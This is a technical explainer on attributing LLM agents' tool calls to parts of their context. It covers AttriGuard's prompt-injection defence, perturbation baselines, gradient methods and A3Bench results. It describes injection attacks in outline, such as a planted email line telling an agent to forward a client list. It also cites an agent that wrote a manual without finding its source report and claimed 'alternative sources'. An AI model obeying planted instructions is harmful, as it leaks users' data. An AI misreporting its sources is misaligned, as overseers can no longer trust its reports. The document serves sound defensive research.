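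Duplicates lower attention weights directly. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) added more and more texts that all led the model to the same false answer, while keeping the context the same length. The highest attention weight on any of their tokens fell steadily, because the texts shared a fixed total of attention. The paper's method reduces this effect by computing attention on random subsets of the context, where fewer copies appear together, and by averaging only the most-attended tokens in each text. On HotpotQA, 95% of the texts it picked were planted ones, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and it took about 10 seconds per output, while TracLLM took more than 100. For closed models such as GPT-5, the method has to use the attention weights of an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B, so its scores describe how the open model processed the context.

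## How AttriGuard rewrites tool results instead of deleting them

Perturbing a context requires choosing a baseline, which is what the model reads in place of the removed text. In leave-one-out and ContextCite, the baseline is usually empty, so deleting a tool result removes its facts, such as an account number, along with any instructions it contained. If the call then becomes unlikely, the agent may have been obeying the instructions or may only have been using the facts. AttriGuard, a prompt-injection defence by He and colleagues, instead rewrites tool results so that the facts stay but the instructions lose their force, then checks whether the agent still makes the call.

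### Replaying one decision

He and colleagues call the quantity they want to measure the control effect of the tool results on a call c:

CE(c) = log P(c | H) − log P(c | H⁰)

H is the context the agent read. H⁰ is the same context with the tool results rewritten so that they still inform the agent but no longer steer it. The formula is the same as for a leave-one-out score, except that H⁰ replaces the shortened context.

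Nobody can build H⁰ exactly. Tailoring it to a particular call would also be circular, because removing the cues that prompted a call requires knowing which cues those were. AttriGuard therefore rewrites every tool result in the same way, whatever call the agent has proposed. It then looks for the call in the agent's new output instead of comparing probabilities:

1. A helper model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main experiments, rewrites any new tool results.
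2. AttriGuard makes a copy of the conversation in which the rewritten results replace the originals. Everything the agent wrote stays the same.
3. The agent's own model reads this copy and chooses its next calls.
4. If the proposed call reappears, the software executes the original version. If not, the agent receives an empty result with a warning about prompt injection and carries on with the user's task.

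The fixed history in the second step keeps the two runs from diverging. If the copy ran freely from the start, the agent might check a calendar before an inbox in one run and after it in the other. Small differences like this build up until the agent no longer faces the same decision in both runs, and a missing call is then weak evidence about the effect of the tool results.

Fixing the history also leaves the agent's earlier reasoning in the copy. If a tool result influenced a late call through that reasoning, AttriGuard can give the result too little credit, as leave-one-out can. But AttriGuard checks every call, so it may stop the resulting plan at an early step.

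### Rewriting by degrees

Light rewriting can leave commands intact, while heavy rewriting can damage the facts. AttriGuard has three levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

- Level 1 turns code-like structures into sentences. A data record with an amount of 100 and a recipient X becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X." He and colleagues suspect that such structures encourage tool calls because agents write their own calls in a similar format.
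- Level 2 also puts commands into the third person. An order to send a report becomes a remark that, according to the text, the report should go out.
- Level 3 also weakens stated reasons and preconditions. "Payment to A is required to complete this task" becomes a claim that the payment is relevant to the task.

The helper model's prompts call for more deletion than these examples suggest. The level 2 prompt tells it to delete anything presented as a message to the AI assistant. In an example from the level 3 prompt, the original text includes an instruction to send Morgan a specific link before enabling an account, but the rewrite keeps only the part about enabling the account. Strong rewriting therefore deletes some text, and it can remove facts that appear inside an instruction.

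Deciding whether a call has "reappeared" is hard because an agent that writes a summary twice will seldom use the same words. AttriGuard requires the same function name and accepts arguments that differ only in formatting. If the arguments differ in other ways, another language model compares the calls in light of the user's request. This model is prompted to block a suspicious change of recipient or web address, but to allow a call that is clearly a logical step towards the user's goal, even if the agent made a different call in the replay. Some calls can therefore pass because they are plausible, even though they did not reappear after the tool results were rewritten.

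Timing causes another mismatch. The agent might make two unrelated calls together in the original run but delay one in the replay, so AttriGuard instructs the agent to make all independent calls at once.

He et al. changed these parts one at a time, using GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. The injected text was disguised as a message from the user and included the names of the available tools.

| Version of AttriGuard | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
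|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (default) | 70.6% | 0% |
| Level 1 | 76.5% | 12.2% |
| Level 3 | 67.6% | 0% |
| Exact matching only | 64.7% | 0% |
| No instruction to group calls | 67.6% | 0.4% |
| Agent acts on the rewritten text | 61.8% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 34 tasks and 230 attacks, so a three-point gap in task completion is a single task, and most of the differences in that column could be noise. About 28 attacks succeeded at level 1 and none at level 2, a difference that is much harder to explain by chance. Both levels used the same agent and attacks and differed only in the baseline. With the weaker rewrite, AttriGuard approved calls that the attacker's text had caused.

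AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the check, because rewriting can lose or blur details that the agent needs for its tool-call arguments, as the last row shows.

### Results on two benchmarks

The main experiments compared AttriGuard with 13 other defences on four agent models (Gemini-2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B). Most of the experiments used AgentDojo, with 882 attack cases left after He and colleagues removed 62 that fell outside the defence's purpose, such as those where the user lets outside text decide what the agent should do. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker only needs to add an item.

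AttriGuard cut attack success to 0% on all four standard attack texts when the agent was Gemini or Llama. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on average 16.9% of the time on Gemini and 15.5% on Llama. With AttriGuard, the success rate was also at or near zero for the other two models. CaMeL, a defence that plans the whole task before the agent reads any outside content, also reached 0%, but agents completed fewer ordinary tasks with it. On Gemini, the completion rate was 38.0% with CaMeL, 67.4% with AttriGuard and 57.6% with no defence. On Llama, it was 37.0% with CaMeL, 54.3% with AttriGuard and 59.8% with no defence.

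Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 points on the travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls. He and colleagues attribute the drop to Llama's choices on long tasks, which vary between the original run and the replay even without an attack. Some calls then disappear from the replay for reasons unrelated to the rewriting. Replaying the conversation with its tool results unchanged would show how often that happens.

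Results were weaker on Agent Security Bench, a second set of simulated agent tasks. Average attack success there was 17% to 52% with AttriGuard, depending on the model, and 44% to 88% without it. The benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user's own request asks for them. AttriGuard correctly attributes those requested calls to the user and allows them, so they count against it. AttriGuard held up much better than the other defences against attackers who adapted their text to it, and failed mainly where the injected action could pass as a sensible part of the user's task.

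Because the agent model makes each decision twice, AttriGuard about doubled Llama's input tokens, from 22,800 to 45,400 per task. Gemini's rose only from 11,900 to 12,800, since the undefended agent had used many tokens carrying out the attackers' instructions. These counts exclude the helper model. Running times, which include it, roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds for Gemini and from 14 to 41 for Llama.

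These results are good evidence that rewriting separates planted commands from ordinary data on AgentDojo. But the method gives one verdict for all the tool results together, so an engineer learns that something in them drove the call but not which result it was in. Rewriting one result at a time would give a verdict for each but require one replay per result. He and colleagues don't test this.

Rewriting also can't show which facts a call depended on. In the refund example, the policy lookup contains a rule and no command, so the rewritten version would still state that broken items qualify for a refund. The model would still issue the refund, even if the lookup were the only copy of the rule. Deleting that copy would lower the refund's probability from 0.90 to 0.02.

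### One email with three baselines

Suppose a user asks an agent to look for a message from Dana and confirm the meeting Dana proposes. The agent finds an email that reads "Can we meet on Tuesday at 3? You must reply today." and writes back to confirm. An engineer wants to know how much the email contributed to the agent's decision to write to Dana, regardless of how the reply is worded. With the original email, the probability that the agent writes is 0.90. This and the other probabilities in the table are invented.

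| Baseline | What the agent finds | Probability of writing to Dana | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No email from Dana | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| Padding token | An email from Dana with filler for its text | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Rewrite | An email that proposes Tuesday at 3 and mentions a reply today | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Deletion tests what the agent would have done if no email had arrived. It would usually have told the user there was no email and stopped. With padding, the agent knows that Dana wrote but can't read the message, and about half the time it asks Dana to send it again. The rewrite tests whether the instruction in the email mattered. It hardly did, because the user had already asked for a reply.

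All three scores are correct, but the email looks like the main cause under one baseline and almost irrelevant under another. A score is hard to interpret unless the engineer knows which baseline produced it.

Now suppose an attacker has added a line to the same email, telling the agent to forward a client list to an outside address, and the agent does so with probability 0.60. Deleting the email might lower this probability to 0.001, a score of 6.40, while rewriting the email might lower it to 0.01, a score of 4.09. Deletion gives the email a high score for both the harmless reply and the leak, and CausalArmor can raise a false alarm over an ordinary bill for the same reason. Rewriting suits a defence better because it gives a high score only for the leak, with 0.02 for the reply. But it wouldn't show an engineer where the agent got the time of the meeting, because the rewritten email still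 contains the time.

### When the replacement is unfamiliar

The email example assumes that the model reacts sensibly to each version of the context. In practice a model may react to the damage as well as to the missing content:

observed change = effect of the missing content + effect of the unfamiliar text

Suppose an agent looked up the weather before issuing a refund, and the weather had no influence on the refund. If an experimenter deletes the weather report but leaves the agent's request for it unanswered, the agent may well repeat the lookup instead of issuing the refund. The refund then becomes less likely, so the weather report gets a high score despite its irrelevant contents. Deleting the request too would avoid leaving it unanswered, but the score would then cover both the request and the report.

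*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that replacing a token with a zero vector, a random token or an arbitrary mask usually gives the model an input unlike any it saw in training. The change in output then reflects how the model extrapolates, not necessarily what the token contributed. Under the paper's definition, an explanation is faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model's training covered interventions of that kind.

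Guide Labs' solution was to train its model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text in which a mask token had replaced randomly chosen words, so masked words are normal input for it. This only helps people who control the training, so it isn't an option for someone explaining a call by a commercial model. It also doesn't settle which question to ask, since masking Dana's whole email would still remove its facts and its commands together.

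Nearly empty inputs can distort gradient scores in a similar way. Integrated Gradients, a widely used gradient method, sums the model's sensitivity to each token as the input is scaled up from all zeros to the real text. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined each stage of this process in a small LLaMA model. When the input was almost blank, the sensitivities were large and fell mostly on the opening tokens. Language models tend to give their first tokens a lot of attention regardless of content, and this tendency dominated the total. In one example it obscured the word "Columbia", which the paper's own method had identified as the main reason the model predicted "liberal".

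### How much the baseline changes the results

*Jacobian Scopes* also directly compares two baselines for replacing tokens, zero vectors and padding tokens. Liu and colleagues ranked the tokens in a passage by their influence on one predicted word, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20%, and measured how far the word's log-probability fell. A larger fall counted in favour of the method that produced the ranking. They ran this test with each baseline on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 English passages and 1,000 German-to-English translations.

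Their main finding, that their new gradient methods outperformed older ones, held with both replacements on the LLaMA and Qwen models but was less stable on Gemma. For translations by the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, Integrated Gradients was the best of five methods with zero vectors, with an average fall of 1.34, but tied for last with padding, at 0.42. Temperature Scope, one of the new methods, went from last to first. The token rankings were the same in both runs, so the change of replacement alone reversed the order of the methods.

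In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues also replaced tokens at random, which gives a rough idea of how much damage a filler does by itself. On translations by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, replacing random tokens with padding lowered the log-probability by 0.85, while replacing the tokens chosen by the best method lowered it by 1.04. With zero vectors, the drops were 0.41 and 1.39. A random choice will hit some words that matter, but the small gap with padding suggests that much of the drop came from disrupting the text.

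A padding token isn't always meaningless to the model, either. Qwen's padding token also marks the end of a text, so the model could treat a gap filled with it as the end of the document.

Work on images shows larger effects. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier. They replaced the most important pixels with 11 different baselines, including black, grey, noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods varied widely with the baseline. Most baselines weren't neutral, because the classifier still confidently named an object when the baseline covered the entire image.

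Picard and colleagues prove that the problem arises even in a linear model, where the output is the sum of each input x multiplied by its weight w. Setting an input to zero changes the output by x × w. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by w/2 on average, whatever the value of x. Suppose one input has value 10 and weight 1, and another has value 1 and weight 3. Zeroing them changes the output by 10 and 3, so the first looks more important. Adding noise changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second does. Since a linear model has no hidden mechanism to misrepresent, the rankings differ because the two baselines measure different things.

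### Filling gaps with fluent text

One alternative is to fill the gap with text that reads normally, as *LIME-LLM* does for text classifiers. Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad", which is unlike the text the classifier was trained on. For each pattern of kept and removed words, *LIME-LLM* instead has a language model write one complete sentence that preserves the kept words exactly. Half of these sentences are meant to keep the classifier's original label and half to change it. LIME then fits its linear model to the classifier's outputs as usual.

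The paper tested this on 150 short texts and compared the scores with words that people had highlighted as important. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, ordinary LIME scored 0.51 for film reviews, 0.34 for hate speech and 0.26 for ungrammatical sentences. With fluent replacements, it scored 0.68, 0.63 and 0.60. A related method that paraphrased the text freely scored 0.39 to 0.48, lower than LIME with fluent replacements, possibly because a paraphrase changes several things at once.

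These figures measure plausibility, and there is reason to doubt that they carry over to faithfulness. *LIME-LLM* tends to remove words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and its prompt forbids synonyms when the aim is to change the label. Replacing "terrible" with "poor" would probably keep the label negative and make the word look unimportant, while replacing it with "great" would make it look decisive. The results therefore depend partly on which words the language model writing the replacements treats as important, and these may well match what people highlight even when the classifier relies on something else.

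Realistic replacements can also put back what the experimenter meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in a removed patch of background, it will probably draw more snow. If it fills in the dog, it may draw snow there too, which adds to the evidence the classifier was using. A language model that fills a gap in a refund policy could write that broken items qualify for a refund, because most policies say so. The tool call would still happen, so the removed sentence would look irrelevant.

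Picard and colleagues found that, among the baselines they tested, those that removed more information generally produced images less like the classifier's training images. They improved on this trade-off by computing, for each classifier, an image that produces almost no activity in the classifier's next-to-last layer. This method has no obvious equivalent for tool results, which have to make sense as part of a conversation.

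### What these studies leave untested for tool calls

Of this evidence, only AttriGuard's involves tool calls. *Jacobian Scopes* scores one predicted word at a time in small models, *LIME-LLM* explains classifiers of short texts, and *Back to the Baseline* covers only images. AttriGuard shows that the strength of a rewrite can change the verdict on a call, but it doesn't score separate pieces of context or compare its verdicts with those from deletion and padding. None of these papers shows how often the top-ranked piece of context for a recorded tool call would change with the baseline, or whether long agent contexts make such changes more or less common.

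An engineer can check this for a single call by scoring the same pieces with deletion, padding and a rewrite. They can also replace a clearly unrelated piece that is about as long as the suspected cause. If that lowers the call's likelihood almost as much as replacing the suspected cause does, the score mostly reflects damage to the context.

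## Gradients and perturbation compared on A3Bench

Deleting, padding and rewriting all make a large change to the context. Gradient attribution instead measures how sensitive the model's output is to small shifts in the numbers representing a token, and it does this for every token at once. A3Bench, a benchmark of questions about agents' tool calls, can be used to compare gradients with leave-one-out and ContextCite on the same trajectories.

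### From a derivative to a score

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers. Let F be the output to explain, such as the log-probability of a recorded call, and eᵢ the embedding of token i. The gradient ∇ᵢF contains one derivative for each number in the list. For a small change δ to the embedding,

F(eᵢ + δ) ≈ F(eᵢ) + ∇ᵢF · δ

Adding up the absolute values of a token's derivatives gives the token one score. Wang and colleagues compared TracLLM with this method, summing the scores over the tokens of each text. They warn that gradients can be very noisy. The score has no sign, so a sentence that counts against a refund can score as high as one that supports it. A variant called input × gradient keeps the sign by multiplying each derivative by the corresponding number in the embedding, then adding up the products.

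The model computes F in a forward pass, from the embeddings through each layer to the output. A backward pass then goes from the output back to the embeddings and computes the derivatives for all the tokens at once, so the number of passes doesn't depend on how many pieces the context has. In one example from *Jacobian Scopes*, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

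Computing gradients takes more memory than scoring deletions. The software has to keep intermediate results from every layer for every token until the backward pass uses them, whereas an ordinary scoring pass can discard most of them. On a long trajectory, a GPU that can handle each deletion may therefore run out of memory on the backward pass. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that computing gradients took more GPU memory than ordinary evaluation, even with smaller batches, but only 3% to 4% of the time that testing every attention head separately would have taken. Gradients also require access to the model's weights, so for a commercial model they have to come from an open proxy.

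### Confident outputs and flat gradients

The approximation above holds only for small changes, and removing a sentence is a large one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

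A confident language model has the same problem. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, prove that if the recorded token has probability p, then

‖∇ log p‖ ≤ √2 × (1 − p) × ‖J‖

J describes how the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, respond to changes in the embeddings. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.9999 makes the bound a thousand times smaller if J stays the same. In one constructed example, a single input number decides between two output tokens. The gradient at the recorded input is about 0.00000004, but reversing the number's sign changes the output to the other token.

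This is a concern for tool calls because a model may be almost certain of a function name or a copied reference number. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B assigned less than 1% of the probability to other tokens in about one in five outputs. Their data came from open-source programs that fill slots in a prompt and send it to a language model. The task was to identify which slots the model had used in its output, and a panel of three other language models supplied the reference labels.

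On the most confident fifth of Qwen3-8B's outputs, the gradient-based method GIF scored 0.625, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Leave-one-out scored 0.842 and ContextCite 0.897. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues added two more copies of a slot's value to the prompt. On this test, leave-one-out scored only 0.671, GIF 0.733 and ContextCite 0.904. The researchers had predicted both failures mathematically: gradients shrink when the model is confident, and deleting one copy has no effect when another remains. Their own method, which learns from labelled examples how to interpret attention weights, scored 0.960 on the first test and 0.990 on the second.

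### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for flat regions is to add up gradients along a path. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input x′, such as all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the flat-function example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with gradients at 20 to 300 points, so the method loses much of the speed advantage of a single gradient.

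In the refund example, suppose that the complaint (A) and the two copies of the refund rule (B and C) can each vary continuously from 0 to 1, and that the refund's probability follows the earlier formula, 0.02 + 0.88·AB + 0.88·AC − 0.88·ABC. With everything present, the ordinary gradient is 0.88 for A and zero for B and C, the same as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients from the empty context gives 0.587, 0.147 and 0.147 for A, B and C, the same as the Shapley values.

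The match depends on how the model treats half-faded text, and a real network may not follow the formula. Sundararajan and colleagues show how the two methods can differ, using a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley values split it equally.

Half-faded text is also unlike anything a language model normally reads. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) note that points on the straight line may lie far from the embedding of any real word, so they route the path near real words. When they masked the top-scoring fifth of the words in film reviews, a small classifier's log-odds fell by 1.65 with their method and by 0.95 with ordinary integrated gradients. They also changed the baseline, so the new path may not account for all of the gain.

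The extra computation doesn't reliably improve the scores. In the zero-vector tests from *Jacobian Scopes*, integrated gradients with 20 points beat input × gradient by more than 0.01 in only one of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

A path can also start from a context in which only one piece is blank. Xu and colleagues note that the scores for that piece's tokens then add up to the effect of replacing it. This amounts to leave-one-out, so it also fails on duplicated text.

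### The questions in A3Bench

Liu and colleagues built A3Bench for their paper on auditing agent actions, which also supplied the earlier ZIP code example. It contains 1,396 questions about tool calls by two agent models, GPT-4.1 (1,141 questions) and Qwen3.5-9B (255). The trajectories come from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and from AgentDojo.

| Question type | Questions | What it traces |
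|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 354 | The rule that governed the call |
| Parameter provenance | 355 | Where the value of an argument came from |
| Failure propagation | 345 | How an earlier failure led to the call |
| Unsafe behaviour | 342 | What led to a harmful call, such as a planted instruction |

Each question has exactly one annotated source, the point where the basis for the call first took effect. Most questions also have several intermediate steps that carried this basis forward. The typical GPT-4.1 question has 23 earlier steps, 19 of them irrelevant.

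One trajectory in the benchmark is an airline cancellation like the one described earlier. The developer's instructions require the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before changing a booking. The customer gives the reservation number, 3RK2T9, at step 4. The agent asks for confirmation at step 7, the customer says yes at step 8, and the agent calls cancel_reservation with that number. For the question about policy, the annotated source is the rule in the instructions, and steps 7 and 8 are intermediate. For the question of where the number came from, the source would be step 4, so no single ranking can put both sources first.

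Choosing a source can require judgement even for an argument. In another trajectory, the customer mentions reservation XEHM4B at step 2 while asking to cancel it, then at step 10 asks to first upgrade it to economy. The annotated source for the upgrade is step 10, because the reservation and the new cabin class first appear together there. Someone interested only in the reservation number could reasonably choose step 2.

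GPT-5.6 proposed the annotations, and people experienced with agent systems reviewed and refined them. Two reviewers then audited the sources, agreeing on 97.2% of the 109 questions they both checked. They settled the 246 disputed labels by discussion. The new method still led the main comparison without those questions. The agreement figure may be somewhat inflated, since reviewers who start from the same proposed answer are more likely to agree. It also reflects how plausible the sources seemed to reviewers, not whether they influenced GPT-4.1.

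### Contrasting the call with an alternative

Liu and colleagues' own method scores the steps of a trajectory for a particular question. It uses a small open model as a proxy and works as follows:

1. A template turns the question into an alternative to the recorded call. For a question about an argument, the alternative is to act without committing to that value. For a question about policy, it is to hold off and continue meeting the policy's preconditions.
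2. The proxy reads the trajectory, followed by a multiple-choice question about what the agent should do next. One option is the recorded call and the other is the alternative.
3. The method subtracts the logit of the alternative's letter from that of the recorded call's letter. It repeats this with the letters swapped and averages the two differences.
4. A backward pass gives the gradient of this average for every token, and the absolute values add up to a token score aᵢ.
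5. The method multiplies aᵢ by exp(Rᵢ/τ), where Rᵢ is the similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words.
6. It adds up the results within each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens. Without this division, long steps would tend to score highly because every token adds a positive amount.

The contrast comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), which takes the gradient of the difference between two possible next tokens. The aim is to find text that favoured one over the other, rather than text that made both more likely.

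A suitable alternative can be hard to find. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first wrong token in a failed run with a token that would have put the model back on a correct path. Only 17% of 300 failures on GAIA2, an agent benchmark whose inputs averaged about 12,400 tokens, had a clear pair of this kind. In most of those, the token scores showed a likely reason for the error, usually a relevant word that had received too little weight. Liu and colleagues' templates always supply an alternative because they describe it in words. But the gradient then explains how the proxy answers a multiple-choice question, which may differ from how it would choose a tool call.

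The fifth step can change the scores greatly. Liu and colleagues set τ to 0.1 for two of their proxies. At that setting, if two tokens have equal gradients but their similarity to the question differs by 0.4, the more similar token gets about 55 times the weight. For the third proxy, τ is 1, and the same difference gives the more similar token only about 1.5 times the weight. This reweighting may well help to find the passage that answers the question, but the reweighted score no longer measures how sensitive the model is to a token.

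### Results with three proxies

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's calls, after using another 100 to choose settings. They compared it with ContextCite, leave-one-out and incremental attribution, which reveals the trajectory step by step and records how much each step raises the likelihood of the call. Hit@1 is the share of questions for which a method ranked the annotated source first, and Hit@5 is the share for which it ranked the source in the top five. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank for the annotated source, so ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give an MRR of 0.58.

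| Proxy | Method | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | MRR | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | ContextCite | 0.424 | 0.645 | 0.537 | 9.90 |
| | Leave-one-out | 0.452 | 0.679 | 0.564 | 9.59 |
| | Incremental | 0.259 | 0.615 | 0.438 | 6.13 |
| | New method | 0.378 | 0.838 | 0.571 | 2.11 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | ContextCite | 0.376 | 0.594 | 0.493 | 16.00 |
| | Leave-one-out | 0.325 | 0.565 | 0.448 | 12.88 |
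| | Incremental | 0.001 | 0.485 | 0.234 | 7.11 |
| | New method | 0.573 | 0.869 | 0.694 | 2.82 |
| SmolLM3-3B | ContextCite | 0.369 | 0.609 | 0.496 | 11.20 |
| | Leave-one-out | 0.343 | 0.567 | 0.460 | 11.05 |
| | Incremental | 0.065 | 0.591 | 0.307 | 6.30 |
| | New method | 0.535 | 0.810 | 0.668 | 2.42 |

The new method leads clearly on Granite and SmolLM. On Qwen, leave-one-out ranks the source first more often, but the new method puts it in the top five more often, so their MRRs are nearly equal.

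ContextCite used 64 forward passes per question, and leave-one-out and incremental attribution each used about 41 on average. The new method used two forward passes and one backward pass. It reduced running time by a smaller factor than it reduced the number of passes. On Qwen, it used about a fourteenth as many passes as leave-one-out but took more than a fifth of the time.

Only the new method was given the audit question, so the comparison is uneven. Liu and colleagues ran the other methods in their original form, which explains the call as a whole. The ablation allows a fairer comparison, since its first two versions also don't use the question and take the gradient of the recorded call's log-likelihood. The table gives MRR.

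| Method | Uses the question | Qwen | Granite | SmolLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No | 0.564 | 0.448 | 0.460 |
| ContextCite | No | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.496 |
| Plain gradient, summed | No | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.448 |
| With length adjustment | No | 0.370 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| With contrast | Yes | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| With contrast and relevance | Yes | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.668 |

Without the question, which approach does better depends on the proxy model. Perturbation does much better on Qwen, while length-adjusted gradients do better on Granite and SmolLM. The length adjustment only changes how token scores combine into a step score, but it alone lowers MRR by 0.04 on Qwen and raises it by 0.12 on SmolLM.

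The contrast improves MRR by 0.09 to 0.13, but the change in question may not account for all of that gain. The contrast also replaces a log-likelihood with a difference between logits, which avoids the factor of 1 − p that shrinks gradients on confident outputs. Liu and colleagues don't separate the two effects. Leave-one-out could use the same contrast, by deleting each step and measuring the change in the logit difference. Both approaches would then be tested on the same question and the same output.

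The question does change the ranking. In a further experiment on 40 cases, Liu and colleagues varied only the question and kept the trajectory and the call fixed. MRR for the original source was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague one, and 0.355 with a question of another type that had a different source. That last question had an MRR of 0.695 for its own source. The pattern was the same when both questions concerned arguments of the same call.

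### Provenance and influence in the labels

Liu and colleagues also combined the three proxies into a full system. When all three rank the same step first, the system chooses it. Otherwise a fourth model, Qwen3.5-4B, picks from their top three candidates. The system found the annotated source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which simply read the trajectory and the question. Their accuracies differed much more within each question type.

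| Question type | Combined system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Parameter provenance | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Failure propagation | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the combined system made an error on parameter provenance, it chose a later mention of the right information 73.3% of the time. In the ZIP code case, it chose the agent's reuse of the code at step 17, while Claude correctly chose the code's first appearance at step 12. The copy at step 17 may still be the one that influenced the call. If so, the benchmark would penalise a perfectly faithful method for choosing it.

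Claude had no access to GPT-4.1's probabilities or gradients and ran no perturbations, yet it outperformed every single-proxy version of leave-one-out and ContextCite. Scoring well on A3Bench evidently depends in large part on reading the log carefully. That skill is useful to measure for an auditor who wants to know which rule applied or where a number came from.

The questions about Qwen3.5-9B's calls allow a more direct check, because researchers can compute scores on the model that made the calls. If the labels recorded what influenced Qwen3.5-9B and the scoring method were faithful, other models' scores should rarely match the labels better than its own. But with Liu and colleagues' method, two Granite models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, achieved a higher MRR than Qwen3.5-9B, even though they were much less likely to produce the recorded call given the same context.

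Liu and colleagues conclude that a useful proxy needn't behave like the agent. That is reasonable for their purpose, since they define the traces as visible provenance and not as causation inside the model. But a proxy can then match the labels better without behaving more like the agent, so its attributions could mislead someone who wants to know what caused a particular call. AttriBoT's small models showed a similar pattern with HotpotQA's human labels.

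## Where methods disagree on 1,351 agent trajectories

On A3Bench, incremental attribution ranked the right source first less often than leave-one-out or ContextCite did. Of the three, only incremental attribution uses the order in which an agent received its information. Two further studies from 2026 compare these methods on agents. The methods got similar results in the first, which covers eight trajectories. In the second, which covers 1,351, leave-one-out and incremental attribution ranked different pieces of context first in nearly a third of trajectories or more.

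### Scoring each step as it arrives

Qian and colleagues proposed incremental attribution as a way to find the step that led an agent to an action. They reveal the trajectory to the model one piece at a time and compute the likelihood of the recorded action y after each piece. The score of piece i is the rise it brings:

gain(i) = log P(y | pieces 1 to i) − log P(y | pieces 1 to i − 1)

Suppose the log-probability of a refund call is −40 after the customer's message, −38 after an order lookup, −9 after a stored memory and −8 after the agent's next thought. Each step's score is the increase from the previous value, so the lookup scores 2, the memory 29 and the thought 1. The scores always add up to the total increase, here 32.

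The method can also take very little compute. Each stretch of text extends the previous one, so software can reuse all its stored computation, which it can't do after a deletion in the middle. For the earlier context of 400 pieces, the model would process the context once and rescore the call 400 times.

Qian and colleagues then score each sentence in the highest-scoring steps by adding Drop, their measure of its necessity, and Hold, their measure of its sufficiency. The context for these scores ends at the selected step, so later copies of a sentence, including the agent's own restatements, can't hide its effect, though earlier copies still can.

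A later step can score higher than the one where a fact first appeared. In one trajectory, a user tells a fitness agent about a knee injury. The agent replaces heavy lifting with a rehabilitation plan and later recommends low-impact exercises. The rehabilitation plan scored higher than the user's message, probably because it is similar to the final recommendation and makes that wording more likely.

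### What eight trajectories can show

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight trajectories, seven of which they designed themselves. Llama-3.1-70B both produced the trajectories and computed the scores, which avoids the uncertainty of using a proxy model. In one case, the agent couldn't find a report it was supposed to turn into a training manual. It wrote the manual anyway and said it had used "alternative sources". Incremental attribution gave the highest score to the user's request, which had described the report's findings, rather than to any search result. An operator could use this as evidence that the agent had made up its sources.

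In 94% of the selected steps, the sentence with the highest combined Drop and Hold score was one that all five annotators had marked, compared with 81% for the top-scoring sentence under both leave-one-out and ContextCite. Computing gradient scores on the long trajectories ran out of memory, so there is no comparable result for that method.

The percentages match 15 and 13 hits out of 16 steps. Even if the 16 steps were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 13 hits would run from about 54% to 96%, which includes the better method's result. Steps from the same trajectory probably aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

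The test also doesn't check whether incremental attribution selected the right steps, which is half of the method. Each technique ranked sentences only within the selected steps, and the annotators didn't mark which step was right. A technique could therefore score a hit by finding the most relevant sentence in the wrong step.

### Results by behaviour

Chen and colleagues test the choice of step directly. Their trajectories come from AgentDojo and two sets of security tests: Stage, which has attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, and Canary, which runs agents with real tools. The behaviour to explain is an action that serves the user's task, a harmful action, or a refusal. Each trajectory has one annotated cause. A tool call and its result count as a single piece of context.

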